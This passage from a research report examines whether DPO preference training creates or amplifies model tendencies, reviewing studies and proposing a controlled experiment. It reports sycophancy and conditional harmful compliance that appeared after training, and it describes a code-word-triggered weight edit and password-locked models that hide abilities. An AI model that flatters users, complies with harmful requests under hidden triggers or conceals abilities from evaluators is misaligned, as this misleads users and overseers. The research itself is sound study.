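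The dictionaries described the chat models' activations only 7% to 9% less well. But on tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed most, the two shared only 10% to 50% of their active features. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate ("feature drift") and doesn't need to create new ones.

They tested this on refusals in Gemma 2 2B. The refusal direction is the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. They tried to rebuild this direction from 64 features in the base model's dictionary and compared two ways of choosing the features.

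| Features chosen because harmful requests activate them in | Similarity to the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| The base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

The features chosen from the chat model controlled refusal, while those chosen from the base model mostly didn't. Only 5 of the 64 were the same. The components of refusal were therefore available in the base model, but harmful requests didn't activate most of the important ones. Galichin and colleagues describe this as reusing existing concepts. By this report's definitions, it could equally be creation, because a preference for refusing harmful requests is a connection between those requests and refusal, and that connection appears to be largely new.

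A good reconstruction is weak evidence that a feature was already meaningful in the base model, because a dictionary of 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can approximate many directions that the model never used. Even the 64 best features accounted for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of DPO, because the chat models had been through their developers' whole post-training.

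In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared training methods more directly, though they used ORPO instead of DPO. ORPO has no reference model and combines imitation and preference training in one stage. They fine-tuned three base models with ordinary SFT, with SFT on answers that include reasoning, and with ORPO. In all three models, every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the directions after ordinary SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning SFT.

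This suggests that training builds at least part of the refusal mechanism and that the method affects the result. However, the training data also differed, which could explain some of the difference between ORPO and SFT. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from the safety dataset alone. ORPO also lacks the reference model that limits how far DPO can move the model from its starting point, so the result doesn't apply directly to DPO.

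### What small changes can do

The survival of an old mechanism shows that DPO didn't erase the old tendency, but not that the new tendency existed before training. GPT-2's toxic neurons would also have survived if the polite behaviour had been new. We know the chosen answers in that study were already the model's default on the training prompts because of how Lee and colleagues generated them, not because of anything they found in the weights.

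Small weight changes don't imply amplification either, because a small change can add a new rule. In a layer whose weights form a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of random numbers with a typical size of 0.03, an activation of length 1 produces an output of length about 0.95. If training adds ukᵀ to this matrix, where u and k are vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity between the old and new matrices is about 0.9994. But for an activation of length 1 that points along k, the addition contributes an output of length 1, slightly more than the layer's normal output, while it contributes nothing for activations at right angles to k.

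Suppose k responds only to an invented code word, and u causes later layers to produce arguments against whatever plan the text describes. The model will then oppose any plan that comes with the code word. It could already argue against plans, but it had no preference connected with that word. The weights would look almost unchanged if compared with those from before training.

The added matrix has rank one, so its output always lies along a single direction. Low rank is therefore no better a sign of amplification than small size. It can also be a product of the training setup, because many researchers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the weight changes to low-rank matrices. Sinha and colleagues used LoRA for all six methods.

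Other studies suggest that the geometry of weight changes is a poor predictor of behaviour. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that fine-tuning runs can generalise very differently even when they move a model's weights by similar distances. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), researchers trained models with DPO on several preferences in sequence. Later training sometimes weakened earlier preferences and sometimes strengthened them, even though the successive weight changes were nearly at right angles. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they measured only the LoRA weights.

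### Evidence of an earlier preference

To show that a preference existed before DPO, researchers could first find a direction for it using only the base model's activations. That direction should predict DPO's effects, such as which neutral prompts will show the largest change in stance. Adding it to the base model's activations should also produce the trained behaviour, and removing it from the DPO model's activations should weaken that behaviour. Random directions of the same length should do neither.

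Yang and colleagues reproduced DPO's effect with edits based on a direction in the pretrained model, but they didn't use the direction to predict what DPO would do. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to make predictions, though for SFT. The method takes seven trait directions from a model before fine-tuning, measures how far the model drifts along them on 115 neutral prompts, and uses the drift to predict harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the training task. Galichin and colleagues cite a study of reasoning by Ward and colleagues (2025), which found a direction in base models that makes them backtrack and that later fine-tuning amplifies.

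By contrast, in Galichin and colleagues' own test, the features they selected from the base model didn't produce refusal. But the base model had no chat format, so they had to read its activations at a different kind of token, and another selection method might have worked better.

Even a direction that passed every test might only separate two positions, without showing that the model prefers either. A model that can process an argument about closing a street probably has a direction that distinguishes opposition from support, and steering along it could produce either. To establish a latent preference, researchers would also have to show that the base model's activations on neutral prompts already lie on one side of this axis. To check where the preference comes from, they could train with DPO on opposite labels, as in Bhatia and colleagues' two datasets. If the model moves equally easily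 either way along the same axis, the preference came from the labels, even though the axis already existed.

Showing that DPO amplified a preference for sycophancy that Olmo 3 already had would require finding a direction in the base model's activations, before SFT, that represents giving in to objections. When a user disputes a correct answer, the base model's activations would already have to lie towards the giving-in end of that direction. Their position along it should also predict which questions the model gets wrong after DPO when the user objects.

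## What released models and their training data show

Researchers could run such a test on Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the base model, the later checkpoints and the preference data. Ai2 (2026) argues that this openness lets outsiders connect a change in behaviour to particular decisions about data and training. For example, they can edit the preference data and repeat DPO from the same SFT model. Nobody planted the tendencies they find this way, which removes one doubt about the planted-trait experiments.

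### A harmful behaviour that appeared during DPO

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 began to comply during DPO with some harmful requests that it had refused after SFT. It complied only when the prompt met an innocuous-looking condition, so standard safety tests would probably miss the change. They took 120 such prompts from real conversations, sampled 100 answers to each and had GPT-5-mini judge them. The SFT model almost never complied, while 7.6% of the DPO model's answers were harmful. The rate varied widely, and in one example from the interpretability company Goodfire's own account of the study, compliance rose from 0% to 95%.

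OLMo 2's preference data contain 378,341 pairs. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The best answer became the chosen one, and a random other answer became the rejected one. To find the pairs responsible for the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri used 150 further prompts that produced it. They ran the DPO model's harmful answers and the SFT model's refusals through the SFT model and averaged the difference in activations. They then ranked all the pairs by how closely the activation difference between the chosen and rejected answers matched the direction of that average. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

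Finally, they edited the data and repeated DPO from the SFT model.

| Change to the preference data | Harmful answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | |
| 30,000 random pairs removed | 6.67% | 13% |
| 30,000 top-ranked pairs removed | 2.86% | 63% |
| Labels swapped on 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% | 35% |
| Labels swapped on 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66% | 78% |
| All pairs involving four source models removed | 1.17% | 85% |

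(Goodfire's account gives the last reduction as 84%.) Removing random pairs made little difference, so the ranking found pairs that mattered. The swaps are harder to interpret because even random ones cut the behaviour by a third. Reversed labels may weaken everything DPO teaches, so some of the 78% may have nothing to do with the ranking.

Dropping four source models also removed much more data than the other changes did, because those models wrote about 93,000 of the chosen answers, a quarter of the total. An LLM judge picked four other models, and dropping those cut the rate to 3.0%, so the problem was not confined to one small group of models.

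### Was the tendency new?

The retraining shows that the preference pairs caused the change, which comparing checkpoints couldn't have established. The DPO model leaned less strongly towards refusal than the SFT model on average, and on at least one prompt it leaned towards compliance instead. This doesn't show that DPO created the tendency to comply. A base model is trained to continue text and has little tendency to refuse, so SFT may have suppressed a tendency to comply that DPO then partly restored.

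Two other results fit this explanation. The share of harmless prompts that the model refused fell from 14.4% to 6.8% during DPO, which suggests that refusal weakened more generally. When Xiao and Aranguri added their averaged direction to the SFT model's activations, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 29%. The SFT model could therefore already give harmful answers, although steering doesn't show that it tended to.

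Settling the question would require testing the base model on the same 120 prompts, in a format it can follow. If the base model mostly complied, DPO brought back an older tendency. If it already tended to refuse, the preference pairs are a better explanation.

Xiao and Aranguri also examined Olmo 3 7B, where the tendency was much easier to see before DPO. On a group of harmful role-play prompts, compliance rose from 39.3% after SFT to 70.0% after DPO, which they describe as amplification. In log-odds, this is a small reversal, from −0.4 to +0.8, because the model went from refusing more often than not to complying more often than not. Compliance was already common after SFT, however. They found these prompts by looking for differences between the SFT and DPO models, so the increase on typical role-play prompts is probably smaller.

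### Sycophancy in base models

Huang and Cai (2026) made the base-model comparison for sycophancy in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, spanning early pretraining to release. They showed each checkpoint a short first-person story and a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", as if the model had already given it. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They measured how much more often the verdict flipped after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

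In Olmo 3 7B, this measure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data was added. The finished base model scored 0.54, before any SFT or DPO. Later training changed the score by roughly 0.15 or less, lowering it in the ordinary instruction-tuned version and raising it in the reasoning version. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change from base to released model was 0.11. Most of these models therefore yielded to users before post-training began.

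This makes it more plausible that some of the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues measured after SFT came from earlier training. But the two tests gave different results for the DPO stage. Blank and colleagues used factual questions that the model had answered correctly itself, and sycophancy more than doubled during DPO. Huang and Cai supplied the first answer and counted every flip, including flips to a better verdict.

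The base models were much less informative about which questions the released models would yield on. For each of 240 stories, Huang and Cai measured how far pressure moved the verdict. They then tested whether an earlier checkpoint's pattern across the stories helped to predict the released model's pattern:

I = 1 − (prediction error with the earlier pattern) / (prediction error without it).

Both predictions also use how the earlier checkpoint answers without pressure. A score of 0 means the earlier checkpoint's pattern doesn't improve the prediction, and 1 means it removes all the remaining error. For predictions of the instruction-tuned Olmo 3 7B, the score was 0.09 using the base model, 0.53 using the SFT model and 0.92 using the DPO model.

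The average tendency to yield moved little during DPO, but increases on some questions can offset decreases on others, so DPO could still have created or reversed the tendency on particular questions. SFT also accounts for a good part of the pattern. Huang and Cai point out that the data, training objective and length of training all change between stages, so they can tell when the pattern formed but not which of these changes caused it.

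### Predicting what DPO will change

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict behavioural changes from the preference data before running DPO. They worked mainly with Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 pairs behind Olmo 3. Goodfire's published viewer for the predictions compares a model's internal representations of chosen and rejected answers before preference training, and flags the differences that DPO is most likely to strengthen. Goodfire calls this model a base model, but the experiments that test the predictions start from Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on Dolci's example answers. A signal present before DPO may therefore have come from SFT.

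The method groups sparse-autoencoder features that tend to occur together. It also sorts the pairs by the content of their answers, ignoring which answer won. For each group of features, u measures how much more often they appear in a pair's chosen answer than in its rejected one. The viewer then compares the average inside a cluster of pairs with the average outside it:

Δ = E_inside[u] − E_outside[u].

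The subtraction removes differences found across the whole dataset, such as chosen answers being longer. The viewer keeps only results with the same sign in both halves of the data.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues sampled answers to Dolci prompts from the models before and after DPO and measured how the features changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Both tests used prompts from the dataset the model trained on, so accuracy on unrelated prompts could be lower.

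The prediction is accurate, with an R² of 0.9, but it is based on the difference between chosen and rejected answers, not on how often the model showed the feature before DPO. It therefore doesn't show whether DPO amplified the feature, reversed it or created it.

The predictions helped identify some changes that the developers presumably didn't want. After DPO on Dolci, models complied with harmful requests more often. They also refused fewer harmless requests, as OLMo 2 did. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plain-language account of the work, general sycophancy barely changed, but the DPO model praised users who asked nonsensical physics questions, which the SFT model had answered neutrally.

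Some Dolci pairs that reward an odd genre of fan fiction provide better evidence of amplification. Bhalla and colleagues filtered these pairs out by searching for wording typical of the genre, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found a considerably larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. They suggest that SFT taught the behaviour and that related pairs in the preference data strengthened it. This is plausible, but the filter may have missed some pairs.

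They also state that DPO almost certainly can't teach a behaviour that is too rare after SFT without damaging the model's other abilities. They cite earlier work for this and didn't test it. When they planted traits to check their methods, they altered 5% of the SFT examples as well as 5% of the preference pairs, so the models had already been trained on the traits before DPO.

### Pairs as a direction

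In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can improve by training on pairs of answers from weaker models. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. The chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which averaged about the same, and the rejected ones from the much weaker 1.5B version. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for DPO on Tülu 3's original preference data, which used answers from much stronger models and GPT-4o as judge.

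Training the Tülu model on answers from two weaker models improved its school mathematics with DPO but worsened it with SFT. Tülu started at 76.0%, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7% and the 1B version scored 44.4%. DPO with the 3B model's answers as chosen and the 1B model's as rejected raised Tülu's score to 81.5%. Slides by Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, report that SFT lowered the score to 70.3% when Tülu imitated the 3B model's answers and to 46.4% when it imitated the 1B model's.

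Geng and colleagues showed the difference between imitation and comparison more clearly in a simpler experiment. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on answers with a fixed number of bold section headings, then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings in the answers | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
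| SFT | 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in the examples. DPO on answers with three headings raised the number from 5.9 to 81.1, because the pairs favoured more headings without setting a target, and the loss rewards a growing gap between the two answers. Suppose each extra heading adds 1 to an answer's log-odds, and the model applies this to answers of every length. An answer with nine headings then gains a factor of e⁶, or about 400, over one with three, although no pair contained nine headings. Swapping the labels reversed the direction, so it came from the data and not from the model's existing preference for headings.

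Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, using a simpler loss than DPO's. Each model there is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on its cosine similarity, α, to the correct direction. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels over another's pushes it along the difference between the two teachers. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student improves if

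(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 · s,

where α_c, α_r and α_0 belong to the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student, and s measures how far the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's own errors. For teachers at 0.3 and 0.1 and a student at 0.6, the left side is 0.128. The student can therefore learn from two teachers that are both much worse than it is, as long as s is small, which it usually is in high dimensions.

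DPO seems to elicit abilities the model already has. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B's own default answers as the chosen ones and a smaller model's as the rejected ones. Training on these pairs raised the average score slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels swapped lowered it to 63.2 instead. The model could already write every chosen answer, so it had no better examples to copy.

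A direction also includes every other difference between the two teachers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single stylistic feature can predict the label when one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones:

accuracy = ½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|,

where p_c and p_r are the shares of the two models' answers that have the feature. If the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 80% of the time. More data doesn't help, since the same gap runs through every pair. Curci and colleagues found that single-model pairs changed the average score of OLMo 2 1B by −0.14 points, while the original data from many models raised it by 4.80. Geng and colleagues had found the two kinds of data about equally good for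 larger models, so the benefit of delta learning evidently depends on the setting.

Olmo 3's sycophancy seems to be another trait that came along with quality. The model that wrote the chosen answers in its single-model pairs was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the one that wrote the rejected answers. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers, and the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The chosen answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that Xiao and Aranguri's method ranked highest had little effect, so the signal must have been spread thinly over the dataset.

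Blank and colleagues also trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on different preference datasets. Sycophancy fell slightly with Tülu's original data and more than doubled with Dolci. Both runs started from the same model, so its existing tendency can't explain why sycophancy fell in one and rose in the other.

### Gemini before its later training stages

In an informal 2026 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that the training stages after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made little difference to most safety-related behaviour in Gemini. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only SFT, and compared them with the production models. The tests covered moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating on a programming task, and behaviour on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only and production models scored similarly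 throughout. The researchers had expected otherwise, and they warn against applying the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

The finding supports checking the SFT data first for the source of a bad habit. But the comparison covers all training after SFT, including reinforcement learning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. It also doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. Similar average scores could hide differences in which prompts trigger the habit, as they did for sycophancy in Huang and Cai's models.

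## How to build a test that can tell the two apart

Researchers who studied released models could vary the preference data but not the model's initial preferences, which earlier training had already fixed. An experiment that varies both could start from Olmo 3 7B. Researchers have already tried most of the necessary steps, though not together.

### Three preferences with different starting points

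The experimenter chooses three pairs of alternatives and labels one alternative in each pair as the target. The choice within each pair should be a matter of taste, so that a more capable model has no reason to favour either alternative.

- The model leans towards the first target, for example stone bridges over concrete flyovers.
- It leans against the second, for example Soviet-era housing blocks over Art Nouveau houses. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) contains ready-made tastes of this kind, including a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.
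- It has no lean on the third, a choice between two invented teas, "dorvel" and "kessin".

A model may already favor or disfavor an invented name because it resembles a real word, so the experimenter should test many names and keep those between which the model is indifferent. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) kept only prompts on which a model's choice between two ordinary words was within two percentage points of 50:50 (a lean of at most 0.08). They also required the model's most probable next token to be one of the two words.

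Their results show how easily such near-even preferences can flip. On one prompt, the original model gave "tie" a 50.44% probability against "jacket", while a version trained with DPO on code chose "jacket". If DPO on code can change a choice between clothes, a new preference for dorvel doesn't by itself show that the labels caused it.

### Measuring the lean beforehand

Multiple-choice questions don't work well on base models, which nearly always picked the first option in Liu and colleagues' tests. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) instead uses sentence beginnings such as "My favorite animal is the" and records the probability of each continuation. It uses separate sets of 50 prompts for training, validation and testing. Another 20 prompts on other topics test whether a model has a favourite animal or just names that animal in any context.

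For the teas, the experimenter could use unfinished sentences such as "Of the two teas, I always choose the". One name may be more probable just because of its spelling, so the experimenter should subtract the log-odds between the two names on unrelated prompts. The base, SFT and DPO models should all get the same unfinished sentences so that their results are comparable. The experimenter can also ask the SFT and DPO models ordinary chat questions, reversing the order of the teas half the time.

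The test has to measure changes in log-odds. A rise from 50% to 80% is a shift of ln(80/20) − ln(50/50), or 1.39. A rise from 5% to 20% is a larger shift, 1.56, although it is half as large in percentage points. The table shows the result of adding 1.39 to the log-odds of four starting rates.

| Target chosen before | Target chosen after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.4% | 12.4 |
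| 20% | 50% | 30 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 |

Preferences for the invented teas start near 50%. Even if DPO shifted every preference equally in log-odds, these would seem far easier to train than a preference that starts at 5% or 90% if we measured the change in percentage points. Measuring that way would bias the experiment towards finding that DPO creates preferences.

Log-odds hide something too, which is how often the model takes either side. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, therefore report two numbers for a pair of opposite answers with probabilities p and n:

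preference = ln(p / n), utility = ln[ (p + n) / (1 − p − n) ].

If the two answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, preference is 1.39 and utility is 0. If the probabilities fall to 0.04 and 0.01, preference is still 1.39, but utility drops to −2.94 because the model gives either answer only 5% of the time in total. This formula doesn't suit free text, where any particular long answer is too improbable, so the experimenter can instead report the share of sampled answers that take a side.

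### The same pairs with different labels

For every prompt, the experimenter instructs the SFT model to write one answer favouring each alternative and matches the two answers for length. DPO then trains three copies of the SFT model on each topic. In the first, the answer favouring the target is always the chosen one. In the second, the labels are reversed. In the third, the target wins in a randomly selected half of the pairs. All nine runs use the same settings. When the labels always agree, the DPO loss has no finite optimum, so every run must also stop after the same number of steps.

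Each topic needs the same number of preference pairs. In Gopalan and colleagues' simulation of their three-answer example, DPO gave the best answer a probability of 48% when the data contained ten comparisons of each pair of answers, but 21% when it contained 50 comparisons of one pair and five of each of the others.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) includes a similar DPO run with random labels. All its DPO runs start from a model that had SFT on both answers in each pair, so the model can produce either one. That step would harm this test, because training equally on both answers would pull every lean the model already has towards zero.

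Let N be the change in the lean towards the target under normal labels, and S the change under swapped labels, both measured from the model trained on shuffled labels. Then

label effect = (N − S) / 2, asymmetry = (N + S) / 2.

If swapping the labels exactly reverses the change, the asymmetry is zero. The table shows invented values of N and S for two extreme hypotheses.

| Starting lean towards the target | DPO only amplifies: N | S | Labels alone decide: N | S |
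|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| −2 | 0 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |

If DPO can only amplify existing preferences, training strengthens the model's starting preference when the labels agree with it and doesn't change it when they disagree. The asymmetry then has the same sign as the starting preference, and the model still has no preference between the invented teas. If the labels alone determine the result, the model's preferences on all three topics shift equally far in both directions, and it acquires a preference between the teas. The log-odds rule predicts this second pattern for ideal training, but shared parameters could produce a result between the two.

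A model's training history may also make its preferences easier to move in one direction than the other. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) saved models at successive points in SFT and trained each on answers written by another. The loss was lower when a later model learned from an earlier model's answers than when an earlier model learned from a later one's, for example 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on Alpaca. They conclude that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, though the earlier models' answers may also just have been easier to predict. A topic on which the base and SFT models lean in opposite directions would help test their conclusion. If the lean moves more easily towards the base model's side, pretraining is probably the source of the asymmetry.

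### Why the baseline matters

*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the baseline. It used SFT on stories, not DPO, but it trained Kimi-K2.6 toward each of two opposite preferences. In one set of stories, a helpful character's body language suggested that they liked spreadsheet work and disliked giving emotional support. In a second set it suggested the opposite, and in a third it suggested neither. The original model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 36% of the time. The rate was 66% after training on the first set, 16% after the second and 43% after the third.

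Measured from the original model, the stories raised the lean by 1.24 and lowered it by 1.08, so the model's existing dislike of spreadsheets seems slightly easier to weaken than to strengthen. Measured from the model trained on neutral stories, the changes are +0.95 and −1.38, which suggests the dislike is easier to strengthen. The label effect, or its counterpart here, is 1.16 from either starting point. Someone who skipped the neutral training could have drawn the wrong conclusion about amplification.

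In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) report the DPO experiment closest to this design. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote sequences of numbers, and a second copy, instructed to love a certain animal, supplied the labels. For each prompt, the chosen sequence was the one whose probability the instruction raised most. They ran DPO with normal and swapped labels, then compared the models with a control on 50 questions about favourite animals. The table shows how often each model gave the target animal a higher probability than the control did.

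| Animal | Normal labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

For cats and lions, the labels clearly determined the direction of the change, even though the answers contained only numbers. But Magistrali and colleagues picked these animals because the judge, another copy of the same model, already had a measurable preference for them. The student probably did too, so the result doesn't show that DPO created a new preference. Their control also always rewarded the more probable sequence, so it wasn't neutral in the way shuffled labels are.

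In a further test, the judge chose which of two sequences it preferred. For cats, the model trained on normal labels beat the control on 82% of questions, and the model trained on swapped labels beat it on 100%. Both models moved in the same direction, so the direction of the labels can't explain the change, though the 82% would have looked like a success without the swapped run.

### Other ways to get the same answers

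The shuffled runs rule out effects of the training text itself, such as a general shift in style. One shuffle may be unusual by chance, so several are better. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) tested a method that weights training answers by human preference, and randomly reassigned those weights ten times in each of four settings. The real weights increased the preference margin more than any of the reassignments did.

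Instructing the SFT model to prefer kessin shows only that it can do so. The number of examples needed in the prompt to produce that preference is more informative, because it gives a second estimate of the model's starting lean. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the log-odds as a starting value plus contributions from examples and from steering. Its predictions of how many examples would switch a model from one concept to another correlated with the actual numbers at 0.97. If each example adds about 0.5 to the log-odds, a model that reaches even odds after four examples started at about −2.

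Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the SFT model and keeps the one that scores best by the rule used to label the preference pairs. If 5% of answers favour the target, the chance that at least one does is 56% for 16 answers and 96% for 64. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats best-of-n, like reward training with a KL penalty, as a reweighting of the starting model's answers. If best-of-n matches DPO, DPO didn't need to make any new behaviour possible. A match wouldn't show whether the SFT model already leaned towards the target, because the scorer would pick out answers for or against any target.

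SFT on the chosen answers alone tests whether DPO needs the rejected ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that of the rejected ones much less. Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings suggests otherwise, since SFT and DPO on the same answers moved the model in opposite directions. If SFT produces the same change as DPO, the chosen answers were enough to cause it, but the change could still be either amplification or creation. Li and Liu point out that this distinction does not depend on the training method.

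For this comparison to work, SFT and DPO must train on the same answers. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give less weight to a particular value, then measured how their judgments of real disputes from Reddit changed. On a scale where 100 would be a complete shift, SFT shifted their judgments by 5.1 to 18.5 on average and DPO by −3.6 to 1.1. But SFT trained on numerical ratings and DPO on written statements, so the difference in results may come from the data format.

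The last comparison is to steer the SFT model with a direction taken from the base model's activations. If this works, it would show that the base model already distinguished the two sides, but not that it favoured either. Xu and colleagues found that preference rises roughly in proportion to steering strength at first and then levels off, and that strong steering makes answers less coherent. It is therefore better to test several small strengths than one large one.

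A failed steering test wouldn't settle whether DPO created a preference or amplified it, because steering can fail even when the model already has the preference. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, note that one fixed direction can't represent every behaviour that depends on context. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links weak steering to training pairs whose activation differences point in inconsistent directions.

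### Calibrating with a known hidden tendency

The experimenter also needs to check whether the test can detect a latent preference, and password-locked models offer a way to do this. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure performance with the password.

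SFT on a single good example often restored most of the ability on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Repeated rounds of DPO on the locked model's own answers to 1,100 problems, labelled by correctness, recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code, provided that the imitated weak model wasn't too weak. DPO did worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce. So if DPO on a model's own samples fails to bring out an ability, that is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

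The experimenter can use the same method to hide a preference behind a password. Before the main experiment, they train one copy of the SFT model, the locked model, to choose dorvel nine times out of ten when the password is present and half the time otherwise. They train a second copy, the twin, on the same prompts to choose evenly in both cases. Without the password, both models have a lean of zero, so measuring the lean alone can't distinguish them. The experimenter then runs DPO on each model without the password, separately with normal and swapped labels. If a latent preference makes training easier, the locked model should move further towards dorvel than towards kessin, while the twin should move equally far in both directions.

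The twin helps prevent false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), training on one correct example restored the hidden abilities of every locked model, but it sometimes also improved models with no hidden abilities. So a quick gain alone doesn't show that a model had a hidden tendency.

Passing this calibration would show only that the test can detect an easy case. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that prompting and further training easily unlock password-locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. A latent preference that arose naturally might be even harder to detect.

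### Preference or memorised answer

A model could learn to write "dorvel" after certain questions without acquiring anything worth calling a preference. The mildest check is to reword the questions. The experimenter has to split the original questions into training and test sets before rewording them, or a test question may be a training question in slightly different words. *LLMAdBench* (2026) likewise splits its questions before adding copies with the answers in reverse order.

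A harder check is whether the preference extends to topics absent from the training data. In *Story Imprinting*, training also affected how often models chose logic puzzles over comforting films or books, none of which appeared in the stories. The model taught to like spreadsheets chose logic puzzles 61% of the time and the one taught to dislike them 32%, compared with 36% after neutral stories. Relative to neutral stories, the log-odds rose by 1.02 for the first model and fell by only 0.18 for the second. A taste for housing blocks could similarly extend to concrete furniture. The teas belong to no wider style, so the experimenter can only test that preference in new situations, such as buying a gift or planning a café menu.

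The test can also take a different form from the training. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports training ten models on immediate reactions to everyday situations, with words naming the belief in at most 1.2% of replies. On a questionnaire not used in training, the models chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from a chance rate of 16.7%.

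The test should measure open-ended writing separately from choices, because the two can change separately. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed OLMo 2 and Zephyr from the base model through SFT and DPO. The trained models' stories became more predictable, by 7% to 9% per token for OLMo 2 and about 25% for Zephyr, as measured by a model from the other family. But when the same models judged pairs of stories, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. To measure open-ended writing in the tea experiment, the experimenter could ask for a scene in a tea shop, without naming either tea, and count how often the characters order each one.

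Trade-offs show how much the preference matters against other considerations. For example, the model could have a budget for a picnic, with dorvel tea at £4 and kessin tea at £3. The tester raises the price of dorvel until the model chooses each tea half the time, and the price difference at that point measures the strength of the preference in pounds. A model may state a preference but not act on it in such a test. In Nie and colleagues' study, training lowered the models' ratings of conformity on new survey questions, but their judgments of the Reddit disputes moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models.

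### What each pattern of results would mean

These readings assume enough prompts and repeated runs to distinguish a real change from noise.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The lean on the teas follows the labels both ways, stays near zero after shuffled labels, and carries over to new situations and free writing | DPO created a preference |
| The same, but only on questions worded like the training data | DPO taught particular answers, with no verdict on preferences |
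| The teas barely move, and the other two topics move mainly in the direction of their starting lean | DPO mostly amplified existing preferences |
| All three topics move equally far under normal and swapped labels | The labels set the direction, so DPO can amplify, reverse or create |
| The model comes to favour housing blocks, which both the base and SFT models leaned against | DPO reversed a preference |
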